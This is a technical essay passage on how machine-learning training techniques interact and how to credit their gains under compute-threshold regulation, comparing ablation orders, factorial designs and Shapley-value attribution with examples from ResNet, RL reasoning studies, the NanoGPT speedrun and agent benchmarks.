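Researchers often build a training recipe one change at a time. If two techniques depend on each other, performance can then fall when one is added and rise by more when the other follows. Bello and colleagues raised the accuracy of ResNet-200 from 79.0% to 82.2% with eight changes to its training, but two of the eight lowered accuracy when first added.

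Two changes lowered accuracy when the team added them. Increasing training from 90 epochs to 350 lowered it by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and the extra epochs became useful only after the team had added more regularization. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and the next change, weaker weight decay, raised it by 1.5.

A developer who kept only changes with an immediate benefit would have discarded both longer training and dropout.

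The size of these interactions is hard to determine because the team added the changes in a single order. The 1.5 points credited to weaker weight decay include any benefit from dropout that appeared once the excess regularization was gone. That figure is also surprisingly high, since weakening the weight decay gained only 0.2 points in the team's separate test on ResNet-200 with similar regularization. The two tests used different held-out images, which may explain part of the gap.

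Retuning again explains the dropout result. Longer training is closer to true synergy because it needed other methods, not just a different value for one setting. But 350 epochs take nearly four times as much compute as 90, so a comparison at fixed compute would not count longer training as a technique. It would show that regularization becomes more valuable in longer runs, which is scale dependence.

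How useful a technique appears can also change within a single run. Kim and colleagues found that, compared with the standard strength, strong weight decay made the loss fall much more slowly at the start of training, then drop quickly near the end and finish lower. An inspector who judged strong weight decay from the first part of a run would have rejected it.

### What one stage of training leaves for the next

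Language models usually go through several stages of training. In pre-training, they learn to predict a broad range of text. Some developers add mid-training, which uses narrower, often higher-quality data. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on worked examples, and reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts so that the model produces more like them.

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's pre-training data, so they can't easily study how these stages interact. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They wrote a program that produces arithmetic word problems of a chosen length and sets the same arithmetic in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters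 on 10 billion tokens of these problems.

In one experiment, pre-training covered one type of story thoroughly, with problems of 2 to 20 operations. Another type appeared only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how common these were. Reinforcement learning then used both types equally. When the second type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the skill did transfer, even to problems with 20 operations. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right steps and the right answer. On this measure, sparse exposure led to gains of up to 60%.

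The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. The researchers used a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the comparison gives no direction for improvement. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 47% chance of at least one success in six attempts, the number in the researchers' compute formula, while a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 0.6% chance. A small amount of earlier exposure can therefore determine whether a stage of reinforcement learning is useful.

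This is probably true synergy, though tuning could change the point at which reinforcement learning starts to work. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning settings for every pre-training mixture. With 128 attempts per problem instead of six, the model that succeeds one time in a thousand would have a 12% chance of at least one success. More attempts could therefore partly replace better pre-training, though they would take more compute and could not help a model that never succeeds. The researchers also compared the mixtures after reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may have existed before it.

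Pre-training can also leave little for reinforcement learning to add. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then made the models more reliable on problems in that range, but they solved no more of them within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, did extend what the models could solve. The two stages can therefore overlap or reinforce each other, depending on which problems pre-training covered.

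Their result for mid-training is weaker evidence of synergy. They split what they counted as a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, and found that a mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Diminishing returns could produce the same result. Suppose spending half the budget on either stage gives a 1.20× gain, and spending all of it on one stage gives only 1.26×. Splitting the budget then gives 1.20 × 1.20, or 1.44×, even though the stages are independent.

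Larger models show signs of a similar dependence. Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has worked much better on Alibaba's Qwen models than on Meta's Llama models. When other researchers mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning data, the models then responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of pre-training data at a more realistic scale. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. They used only general text for one model, while for the other three they used reasoning problems with answers for a fifth of the data. They then fine-tuned all four on the same small, high-quality set of worked examples.

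| Reasoning data in pre-training | Score after pre-training | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, diverse set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The scores fall after fine-tuning because the team switched to harder tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Adding the high-quality set to the diverse one did not change the average after pre-training, but raised it by 4.25 points after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues interpret this as a latent benefit that fine-tuning unlocked. A regulator who measured gains at the end of pre-training would have missed this benefit.

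Other explanations are possible. Although the average after pre-training was unchanged, scores fell by 3.2 points in mathematics and rose by 2.7 in programming, so part of the benefit was already visible. The harder tests may also have picked up differences that the easier ones could not. And the team used the same high-quality set for fine-tuning, so the model that had it in pre-training got more practice on those examples.

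The model pre-trained without reasoning data scored 34.01 after the team doubled its fine-tuning data, still below the 37.33 of the weakest model pre-trained with some. This makes it less likely that the lower-scoring model simply needed more fine-tuning. Its learning rate may still have been unsuitable, because all the models used the same rate in fine-tuning, and a model new to reasoning problems might need a different one.

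The team also claims that the advantage of early reasoning data grows at every stage. The model with both sets leads the model with neither by 11.4 points after pre-training, 21.0 after fine-tuning and 18.7 after reinforcement learning. The advantage lasts, but these averages cannot show that it keeps growing because each comes from a different group of tests.

### How much tuning a fair comparison needs

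The search procedure that Kim and colleagues used suggests how many training runs it takes to rule out missing retuning. They adjusted the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay. Starting from their best guess, they tried moving each setting one step up and one step down, and stopped when none of these six neighbours did better. Even if the first guess is right, confirming it takes seven runs. Doing this for the baseline, A, B and the combination takes at least 28 runs, compared with four for an untuned test. Each additional setting adds at least two runs per recipe.

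Unequal tuning can also bias the result. A laboratory may spend months tuning the full recipe it plans to release and very little time tuning the versions with one technique missing. Its ablations would then tend to show strong synergy even between independent techniques.

Kim and colleagues found that the smallest model's weight decay did not work well for larger models trained on the same text. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes stayed near 16. A regulator may therefore be able to save compute by tuning small models and reusing the settings on large ones, provided the data is scaled too, though these experiments went no further than 1.4 billion parameters and 1.6 billion tokens.

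Whether a changed setting counts as a new technique is a matter of definition, which more training runs cannot settle. Any developer can try a few learning rates, but a weight decay 30 times the usual value was unusual enough to be a research finding. Bello and colleagues likewise observe that earlier researchers had used weaker weight decay without pointing out how much it mattered alongside other regularization. A regulator could define the baseline recipe to include a range of permitted values and a fixed number of tuning runs. A developer who used a weight decay of 3.2 would then have introduced a second technique if the range ended at 0.4, but would only have tuned the first technique if it ended at 6.4, the highest value Kim and colleagues allowed in their search.

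## Why ablation results change with order and direction

A technique's measured gain depends on what else is in the recipe during the test, even if a regulator tunes every recipe fairly and settles what counts as a technique. Some researchers add one technique to an old recipe (add-one-in), while others remove one from a new recipe (leave-one-out). Others add the techniques to the old recipe one after another and credit each with the improvement it brought (sequential ablation). For A and B, these methods use the same four training results but give different answers.

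| Method | Gain of A | Gain of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.155× |
| Leave-one-out | 1.36× | 1.43× | 1.95× |
| Sequential, A first | 1.05× | 1.43× | 1.50× |
| Sequential, B first | 1.36× | 1.10× | 1.50× |

The leave-one-out figures are what each technique is worth in a recipe that already contains the other.

Whether a technique exceeds a gain threshold of 1.30× depends on the ablation method. Neither technique exceeds it under add-one-in, and both do under leave-one-out. When the techniques are added in sequence, only the second one exceeds it.

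Sequential ablation is the only one of these methods that always gives gains that multiply to the joint gain. It has to, because the compute for the middle recipe (952 units if A comes first) cancels out:

(1,000 / 952) × (952 / 667) = 1,000 / 667

When a researcher adds techniques A and B one at a time, all of the extra gain from combining them is credited to whichever one the researcher happened to add last. The separate gains add up to the total gain, which makes this division look more objective than it is.

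### Leave-one-out gains and synergy

The leave-one-out gain of A is G(AB)/G(B), and that of B is G(AB)/G(A). Multiplying them gives

G(AB)/G(B) × G(AB)/G(A) = G(AB) × S

where S is the synergy ratio, G(AB) / (G(A) × G(B)), measured from the baseline. All the gains are positive numbers, so the product is larger than the joint gain exactly when S is above 1. In the running example it is 1.50 × 1.30, or 1.95×. The add-one-in gains multiply to G(AB)/S, so they miss the joint gain by the same factor in the other direction.

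With only two techniques, the recipe without B is the same as the recipe with A alone, so one training run serves as both the add-one-in test of A and the leave-one-out test of B. If that run performs badly, adding A appears useless and removing B appears very harmful.

Overlap reverses the pattern, so the leave-one-out gains multiply to less than the joint gain. The two data filters that each give 1.10× alone and 1.12× together have leave-one-out gains of 1.02× each, which multiply to less than 1.12×. As with the grid of models and datasets, when the product of the individual gains is above the joint gain, it indicates overlap if the tests start from the old recipe and synergy if they start from the new one.

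*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j* describes a small case of overlap. Thomas trained GPT-2-style models with 163 million parameters and tested five changes, each added alone to the same baseline. Loss fell by 0.090 with a higher learning rate that varied over the run, 0.050 with dropout removed, 0.049 with weaker weight decay, 0.022 with extra constants in the attention step (QKV bias) and 0.013 with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. These reductions add up to 0.224, but all five changes together reduced the loss by only 0.087, slightly less than the learning-rate change alone.

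Without the QKV bias, the other four changes reduced the loss by 0.114. The bias therefore lowered the loss by 0.022 when Thomas added it to the baseline but raised it by 0.027 in the full recipe. He ran each recipe only once and suspected that the benefits of the bias and of gradient clipping were random variation, so the change of sign may not be real. The shortfall of 0.137 in the total is much larger than either of those effects. Weaker weight decay also lost most of its benefit when combined with other changes, since removing it from the four-change recipe raised the loss by only 0.013.

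### Four components of the modern Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues report the same kind of gap in the current version of their paper, but most of their tests ran in the opposite direction, starting from their Modern Transformer and reverting one component at a time. The table gives the gain of each newer component over its older counterpart.

| Component | Gain of the newer version |
|---|---|
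| Activation function, the formula for how strongly each unit responds (SwiGLU over GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Position encoding (rotary over sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Place of the normalization step (before attention, not after) | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization (RMSNorm over LayerNorm) | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Normalization counts as one of the four components but has two rows because the team tested its placement and type separately. The direction of the activation test is unclear because the paper describes the starting model as the Modern Transformer, which uses SwiGLU, but also says it uses the older GeLU. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but when the team reverted all four components at once to get the Retro Transformer, the gain lost was only 1.33×.

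The team calls such gains "sub-multiplicative" and concludes that multiplying the results of single ablations overstates the combined gain from a set of improvements. The arithmetic is correct. For leave-one-out results, however, the proof above indicates synergy between the components, though the team's conclusion could easily be mistaken for a finding that they overlap. If there were only two components, the synergy ratio measured from the old recipe would be 3.55/1.33, or about 2.7.

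Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap by analogy with a car. The engine from a Model T, Ford's early mass-market car, might run much worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it do not suit it. Measuring progress by putting one old part at a time into a modern car would therefore overestimate the contribution of every part.

A modern car does badly with an old engine because its other parts rely on a modern one. By the same reasoning, a modern engine might do little for a Model T. Someone who upgraded the old car one part at a time would see small gains until most of the parts were in place, so the upgrades would be synergistic from that starting point.

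The 3.55× and the 1.33× come from different methods. The 3.55× is based on comparing individual training runs for single components, while the 1.33×, the joint figure, comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, using only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The comparison is at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the 1.33× relies on extending the curves below the range of the fit. A footnote in the paper gives the joint figure as 2.7× when individual training runs are used on both sides. The ratio of 3.55 to the joint figure then falls from about 2.7 to 1.3, close to that of A and B.

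If the two-technique formula held, the 1.33× figure would also imply that the gains from adding each component alone to the old recipe multiply to 0.50×, so at least one component would have to be harmful. The 2.7× figure would imply a product of about 2.05×, which is easier to believe.

The paper's second comparison, against an LSTM, adds little independent evidence because it carries over the discrepancy from the first. The team multiplied the same 3.55× by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, about 6×, to predict a joint gain of 21.7×. The measured joint gain is 7.9×, so the ratio is again about 2.7. With individual training runs, the joint gain over the LSTM is 5.9×.

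### What the untested combinations leave open

The two-technique proof is not enough to settle the question for four components. There are 16 possible recipes, and the team's results cover roughly six: the full recipe, the old recipe and the four with one component reverted. Suppose for simplicity that all four components matter equally. Each is then worth 1.37× by leave-one-out, since 1.37⁴ is about 3.55. The table shows two ways to fill in the missing results.

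| Newer components in the recipe | Overlapping case | Synergistic case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Any one | 1.30× | 1.20× |
| Any two | 1.60× | 1.50× |
| Any three | 1.97× | 1.97× |
| All four | 2.70× | 2.70× |

Both columns agree with the measurements. In the first column, the four single gains multiply to 2.86×, more than the joint gain of 2.70×, so the components overlap when measured from the old recipe. In the second column, they multiply to only 2.07×, so the synergy ratio is 1.30.

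The measurements do support a weaker conclusion, that some of the components reinforce each other at some stage, even if the set as a whole overlaps. Whatever order the four components are added in, the gains from each step multiply to the joint gain of 2.7×. The leave-one-out gains multiply to more than that, so at least one component must add a larger gain in the full recipe than it did at its place in the order.

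Testing four more recipes, each adding one newer component to the Retro Transformer, would show which column is closer to the truth. These tests would take very little compute, since all the paper's final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

The main reason for caution is again the small scale. The single ablations used a model with 3.6 million parameters. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 200 tokens, and 10¹⁵ FLOP is a billionth of the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft. Gundlach and colleagues chose this target loss because it was the lowest that every ablated model could reach. They found that the Modern and Retro Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the joint gain may hold at larger sizes. However, they did not repeat the single reversions at those sizes, and the interactions could change.

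Unequal tuning may also explain part of the gap. The team tried three learning rates for each single reversion, and more only if the best one differed from the default. For the full Retro Transformer, they tried eight at each of 11 sizes. If a model with a single reversion had a poor learning rate, the reverted component would look more valuable than it is, which would inflate the 3.55× figure.

For their historical totals, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the individual gains so that their product equals the joint gain, scaling all the logarithms by the same factor. Each technique's share still depends on whether the test removes techniques or adds them. In the running example, scaling the leave-one-out gains gives 1.21× for A and 1.24× for B, while scaling the add-one-in gains gives 1.15× for A and 1.31× for B, which puts B just over the threshold.

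### Credit in a fixed order

Reports on new training methods often list the steps with a score after each. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-32B, one of Alibaba's open models, on competition mathematics. With plain GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem, the model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Five changes raised the score to 50%.

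| Change, in the order added | Effect on training | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong Filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens become more probable faster | 38 | +2 |
| Soft Overlong Punishment | Adds a gradually rising penalty for very long answers | 41 | +3 |
| Token-Level Loss | Gives longer answers more weight | 42 | +1 |
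| Dynamic Sampling | Drops problems that the model always or never solves | 50 | +8 |

The table does not establish that Dynamic Sampling is the most important of the five techniques, because it covers only one of the 120 orders in which they can be added. It includes six of the 32 possible recipes, and only Overlong Filtering has a result on plain GRPO.

These techniques probably interact, given how they work. Overlong Filtering and Soft Overlong Punishment both deal with answers that run too long, so whichever was added first was probably credited with some of the gain the other would have produced. Clip-Higher and Dynamic Sampling are also related. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, and Yu and colleagues saw the attempts become nearly identical during plain GRPO training. Clip-Higher keeps the attempts varied, while Dynamic Sampling replaces problems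 where all the attempts succeed or all fail.

These two techniques could overlap, since each eases a shortage of useful problems. They could also reinforce each other if more varied attempts leave more useful problems for the sampler to find. An 8-point gain at the final step is compatible with either possibility.

The scores also do not translate directly into compute-equivalent gains. Dynamic Sampling generates extra answers and discards some of them, so each training step uses more compute. The team reports that training still converged in less time because it needed fewer steps, but a regulator would need the compute used for each row of the table to make the conversion.

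Yu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a system of interdependent parts, in which changing one can have unforeseen effects on the others. But they also write that each technique contributes several points. Token-Level Loss added only one point, and they value it mainly because it made training more stable. Later steps may have relied on that stability.

### The history of the NanoGPT speedrun

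The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition with a much longer sequence of steps. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, and the fastest time wins. Each record builds on earlier ones. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speed-up. According to Wang (2026), it had fallen to 77.34 seconds by June 2026, a speed-up of about 35×.

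Trendshift's copy of *Modded-NanoGPT*, the competition's official page, lists the steps up to May 2025. The table shows the four largest steps and the introduction of Muon. This optimizer originated in the speedrun, and developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2.

| Record | Changes | Minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43× |
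| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 5 | Padded embeddings, new activation function, zero initialization, extra normalization | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47× |
| 9 | Extra skip connections, momentum warm-up, a soft limit on outputs | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32× |
| 12 | Faster attention code with a much longer context | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43× |

The gains here are in time, and some come from better use of the chips, so they are only a rough guide to compute. If a regulator had applied the 1.30× threshold to each step anyway, only records 2, 5, 9 and 12 of the first 21 would have crossed it. The other 16 steps multiply to about 3.9× and include Muon, which METR gives as its example of a breakthrough.

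Three of the four steps over the threshold combine several changes. Under the competition's rules, contestants must repeat their runs enough times to show that a new record reaches the target loss, but they don't have to show that every change in it helps. Record 2 also mixes a technique with a retuned setting.

In April 2026, METR divided the 31× by where the ideas came from. Imported ideas, which contestants took directly from a paper or software library, account for 6.7×. Adapted ideas, which needed significant changes, account for 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun account for 1.6×. On a log scale, these are about 55%, 32% and 14% of the total.

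METR does not give the formula. The three factors multiply to about 32×, which matches 31× after rounding, so they are almost certainly the products of the steps in each class. The method thus assigns credit sequentially, in the order set by the history of the competition. One researcher assigned the labels with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Each record got one label for origin, even if it contained five changes.

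The invented share, which is the smallest, depends heavily on how METR labels the records. Muon's first appearance gave 1.26×. Record 4, which improved Muon, gave another 1.12×, and record 6, which spread Muon's work across the chips, gave 1.16×. METR classes only one of the first 20 records as invented, Muon itself, so the two follow-ups must count as adapted or imported. Crediting them to the invention would raise the invented share from 1.6× to about 2.1×.

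The order matters as well. The first 20 records mostly brought in known techniques that the baseline lacked, while a third of the later ones were inventions, which had to improve a recipe that was already about 15× faster. Some of those inventions might have been useless without the earlier imports, and others might have gained far more on the original baseline. The 6.7× therefore fairly describes what happened when people added imported ideas, but it doesn't estimate how much slower the final recipe would be without them.

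The value of a technique such as Muon can vary considerably between recipes. The competition page reports that Muon makes about 1.5× better use of training data, and Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* cites other researchers' finding that it acts like roughly twice the compute. These are different measures from the 1.26× gain in time, so the recipe accounts for only part of the difference.

Contestants' own estimates for single changes don't resolve the problem. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with a rough number of seconds saved by each, for a total of 28 seconds, but a 20% drop from just under three minutes is about 36 seconds. Interactions between the changes could explain the 8-second gap, but so could rounding or changes left off the list. Three of the 16 changes share one code submission, so someone had to divide its benefit among them by judgment.

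METR also warns of survivorship bias, because the list of records contains only ideas that worked. A technique that slows training until a second one is added would never set a record alone. The opposite error is to keep a technique that no longer helps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a related contest to reduce the number of training steps, in which AI agents added many changes to the optimizer. Thorough leave-one-out tests on the best recipe showed that some components were harmful. Removing them and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps and helped reduce the total to 2,930.

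### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment avoids the choice of order by testing every combination. With n techniques, each included or omitted, there are 2ⁿ recipes, which means four for A and B, 16 for four techniques and 1,024 for ten. Researchers can use the complete results to calculate any add-one-in, leave-one-out or sequential figure, as well as every interaction.

The usual summary for one technique is its main effect, the average difference it makes across all settings of the others. On the log scale, A's main effect is halfway between 1.05× and 1.36×, or about 1.20×, and B's is about 1.25×. For two techniques, the main effect is the same as the average over the two orders of adding them, which is the idea behind the Shapley value. A regulator should not read a main effect as the gain a developer would get in any particular recipe.

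Factorial experiments also need fewer runs to measure effects precisely when results are noisy. Suppose each result has a random error of 2%. The difference between one run with a technique and one run without it then has an error of about 2.8%. In a 16-run factorial, every main effect is the difference between the average of eight runs and the average of the other eight, so the error falls to 1%. Testing four techniques one at a time with the same precision would take 40 runs, eight for the baseline and eight for each technique.

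The compute needed still grows quickly with the number of techniques, especially with proper tuning. If each recipe needs seven runs to confirm three settings, as in Kim and colleagues' search procedure, testing every combination of four techniques takes 112 runs, and testing every combination of ten takes 7,168. Even without tuning, ten techniques require 1,024 runs. At 10²² FLOP each, these would use about 10²⁵ FLOP in total, ten times the largest single run that the MIRI draft allows.

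A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only a planned subset of the combinations. For four techniques W, X, Y and Z, one can test just the eight recipes that use an even number of techniques: the baseline, the six pairs and all four together. However, some effects then become impossible to tell apart.

To measure the interaction between W and X, one compares the recipes that contain both or neither (the baseline, WX, YZ and WXYZ) with those that contain exactly one. The same four are also the recipes that contain both or neither of Y and Z, so the calculation measures the interaction between Y and Z as well. If the result is large, the synergy could come from either pair, or partly from both. The WY and XZ interactions are mixed together in the same way, as are the WZ and XY interactions.

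Synergy among three techniques is harder to detect. Suppose X, Y and Z have no effect alone or in pairs but give 1.80× together, and W never has any effect. In the half-size experiment, the only recipe with X, Y and Z also contains W. Seven recipes score 1.00× and the eighth scores 1.80×, so each of the four techniques appears to have a main effect of 1.16×. A regulator would either restrict W along with the others or clear all four. The full 16 runs would show that W contributes nothing.

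The table gives standard designs for ten techniques.

| Runs | What the experiment can separate | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Single techniques from one another | Single techniques with pairs |
| 32 | Single techniques from pairs | Pairs with other pairs |
| 128 | Single techniques and all 45 pairs | Both with larger groups |
| 1,024 | Every effect | Nothing |

Statisticians accept these mixtures because interactions among many factors are often small. An engineer who wants a good recipe quickly can reasonably assume they are small, but a regulator looking for unexpected synergy cannot.

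A smaller first check needs only 12 runs for ten techniques: the baseline, each technique alone and the full recipe. This gives the synergy ratio for the whole set but doesn't show where any synergy comes from. If the ratio is high, the regulator can split the techniques into two groups of five and test each group as a whole. Comparing each group's joint gain with its members' single gains shows whether the synergy lies within that group or arises between the two. A ratio close to 1 is harder to interpret because opposite interactions can cancel out. For example, if one pair has a ratio of 1.30 and another has 0.77, the full set would look independent, even though a developer could leave out the overlapping pair and keep the synergy.

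## Sharing a joint gain with Shapley values

The ablation methods disagree about how much A and B each contribute. The Shapley value gives a single answer by averaging the gain from adding a technique across all possible orders of the techniques. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among members whose work depends on one another.

The average over all orders is also the same whether techniques are added or removed. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) point out in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* that removing features in reverse order gives each the same credit as adding them in the original order. Two regulators who agree on the old and new recipes will therefore get the same shares, whichever recipe they start from.

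### The formula and its four conditions

Let n be the number of techniques and v(S) the value of the recipe that contains a set S of them, with the baseline worth zero. The Shapley value of technique i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The second bracket is what i adds to a recipe that already has S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The techniques before i can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three techniques, the weight is 1/3 for adding i to the baseline, 1/6 for adding it to each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for adding it to both.

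Because these shares add while CEGs multiply, the natural choice for v is the logarithm of the CEG. Exponentiating the shares then gives factors that multiply to the joint gain.

Shapley started from conditions that a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two techniques that add the same amount to every recipe get equal shares.
- Null player: a technique that adds nothing to any recipe gets nothing.
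- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two measures, each share is the sum of the shares under the two measures. A regulator who adds up log gains on two tests can divide the total, or divide each test separately, with the same result.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. Add-one-in and leave-one-out fail efficiency, because their figures need not combine to give the joint gain. Sequential ablation fails symmetry, because two identical techniques can get different credit depending on their order.

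Moehle and colleagues give a practical example of what the simpler methods miss. They simulated a stock portfolio with seven optional features, one of them a limit on risk. The limit received no credit for reducing risk when it was added alone, because the plain index portfolio was already safe. It became useful once the forecasts of stock returns had pushed the portfolio into riskier positions. Strong weight decay is similar, since it is most useful when training a model large enough to overfit.

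### Dividing 1.50× between A and B

Two techniques have only two possible orders, so the whole calculation fits in a small table of natural logs.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log gain if A comes first | 0.049 | 0.357 |
| Log gain if B comes first | 0.310 | 0.095 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.179 | 0.226 |
| Shapley value as a CEG | 1.20× | 1.25× |

The two shares multiply to 1.50×. For any pair, each share can be calculated directly as the technique's gain alone times the square root of the synergy ratio. Here the ratio is about 1.30 and its square root 1.14, which gives 1.05 × 1.14 for A and 1.10 × 1.14 for B. In logs, each share is the technique's gain alone plus half of the extra gain.

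Neither share reaches the 1.30× threshold, although the recipe is well over it. This gets worse as recipes grow. If five equally important techniques produced the 1.50×, each would have a share of 1.08×, so a rule that compared Shapley shares with a fixed threshold would become more lenient the more techniques a developer combined. (The Shapley–Shubik index, a relative of the Shapley value that looks only at who takes a total over a threshold, belongs to the next section.)

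In the factorial example, techniques X, Y and Z do nothing alone or in pairs and give 1.80× together. Whichever is added last gets the entire gain. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the log gain, or 1.22×. Leave-one-out would credit each technique with the full 1.80×, and add-one-in would credit none of them.

If a fourth technique, W, never has any effect, the null player condition guarantees it a share of exactly 1.00×. The shares of X, Y and Z still multiply to 1.80×, while their main effects multiply to only 1.55×. A main effect gives equal weight to every combination of the other techniques, whereas the Shapley value weights each combination by the fraction of possible orders in which exactly those techniques are added first. Game theorists call the equal-weight version the Banzhaf value. It treats X, Y and Z alike, but its shares need not multiply to the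 total gain.

### Processors, hyperparameters and agents

Engineers already use Shapley values to attribute a system's performance to its parts. *Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses them because ordinary ablations of a processor design gave contradictory results.

They began with a large processor and reduced two parts of it. The caches, which store recently used data for quick access, went from 256 kB to 64 kB at the first level and from 4 MB to 1 MB at the second. The load queue, which holds pending reads from memory, went from 256 entries to 12. When they shrank the caches first, the smaller queue seemed to cause about nine times as much slowdown as the smaller caches. When they shrank the queue first, the smaller caches seemed to cause nearly all of the slowdown.

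The processor slows down badly only when it has both small caches and a short queue. A long queue makes up for small caches by letting the processor wait for many reads at once, and large caches return data so quickly that a short queue seldom matters. Shapley values attribute the slowdown almost evenly to the two reductions, with slightly more to the caches.

The team then applied the method to a design based on the ARM N1, a commercial processor core. For each program they took 2,000 samples and averaged over 200 random orders per sample, which required more than 143 million performance estimates. This was feasible only because Concorde, their machine-learning model of a processor, makes an estimate in under a millisecond with an average error of about 2%. The job took about an hour, and they calculate that a conventional simulator would have needed about a month on a 1,024-core server.

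Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, come closer to the problem of training recipes. They study hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Their "ablation game" compares a default configuration with a tuned one. For every subset of the hyperparameters, they set that subset to its tuned values, leave the rest at their defaults, and measure the resulting model. This is a full factorial experiment in which each "technique" is a changed setting. Earlier ablation tools for hyperparameters changed settings one after another.

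A second version, the tunability game, searches for the best values of the chosen subset while the others stay at their defaults:

v(S) = best performance over all values of the hyperparameters in S

Shapley values in this game cannot be negative, because being able to tune one more setting can't make the best result worse. The equivalent for training techniques is to retune every recipe before calculating the shares.

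Wever and colleagues also show how the choice of v can distort importance. In a made-up example, each of two hyperparameters adds one point if set correctly, but the first has two possible values and the second has many more. Suppose the second has ten, and importance is measured by the variance in performance under random settings. The first hyperparameter then scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, because a random setting is rarely correct for the second. In the tunability game, both score 1.

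Across the benchmarks, larger groups of hyperparameters did interact, but terms for single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement. That is mildly encouraging for a regulator who can test only pairs, but a regulator worried about unexpected synergy is looking for exceptions to this pattern.

Language-model agents take less compute to study because the combinations don't require any training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, introduced CapaBench, which divides an agent into four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection on failures. A small model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four by default. They ran each of the 16 possible subsets of modules on a stronger model, leaving the rest on the default, and did this for nine models on more than 1,500 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Shapley values in percentage points.

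| Task | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 18.0% to 83.4% |
| Theorem proving | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 5.5% to 85.3% |
| Operating system | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 1.0% to 60.8% |
| Robot cooperation | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 | 8.9% to 92.6% |

The shares in each row add up to the rise in the score, apart from rounding. The most valuable module changes with the task, so a technique's share is specific to the test.

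In algebra, giving Claude only the planning module lowered accuracy from 21.6% to 18.4%, though the paper describes this step as an improvement. Accuracy was 63.2% with planning and action, and 78.0% with reasoning as well. Planning still has a positive Shapley value for mathematics as a whole, so it must have helped in other combinations.

Yang and colleagues also claim that modules with high Shapley values reliably perform well when combined. They built agents from the highest-value modules of different models, and on several tasks these agents beat every single-model agent. In mathematics, however, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules scored 86.6%. This exception makes sense because the team had measured each module alongside Llama 3 and modules from the same model, but not alongside the other models' modules it was later combined with. A Shapley value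 divides a gain that has already been measured, so it can't be relied on to predict what a regulator would most like to know, the gain from a new combination.

### Reporting the joint part separately

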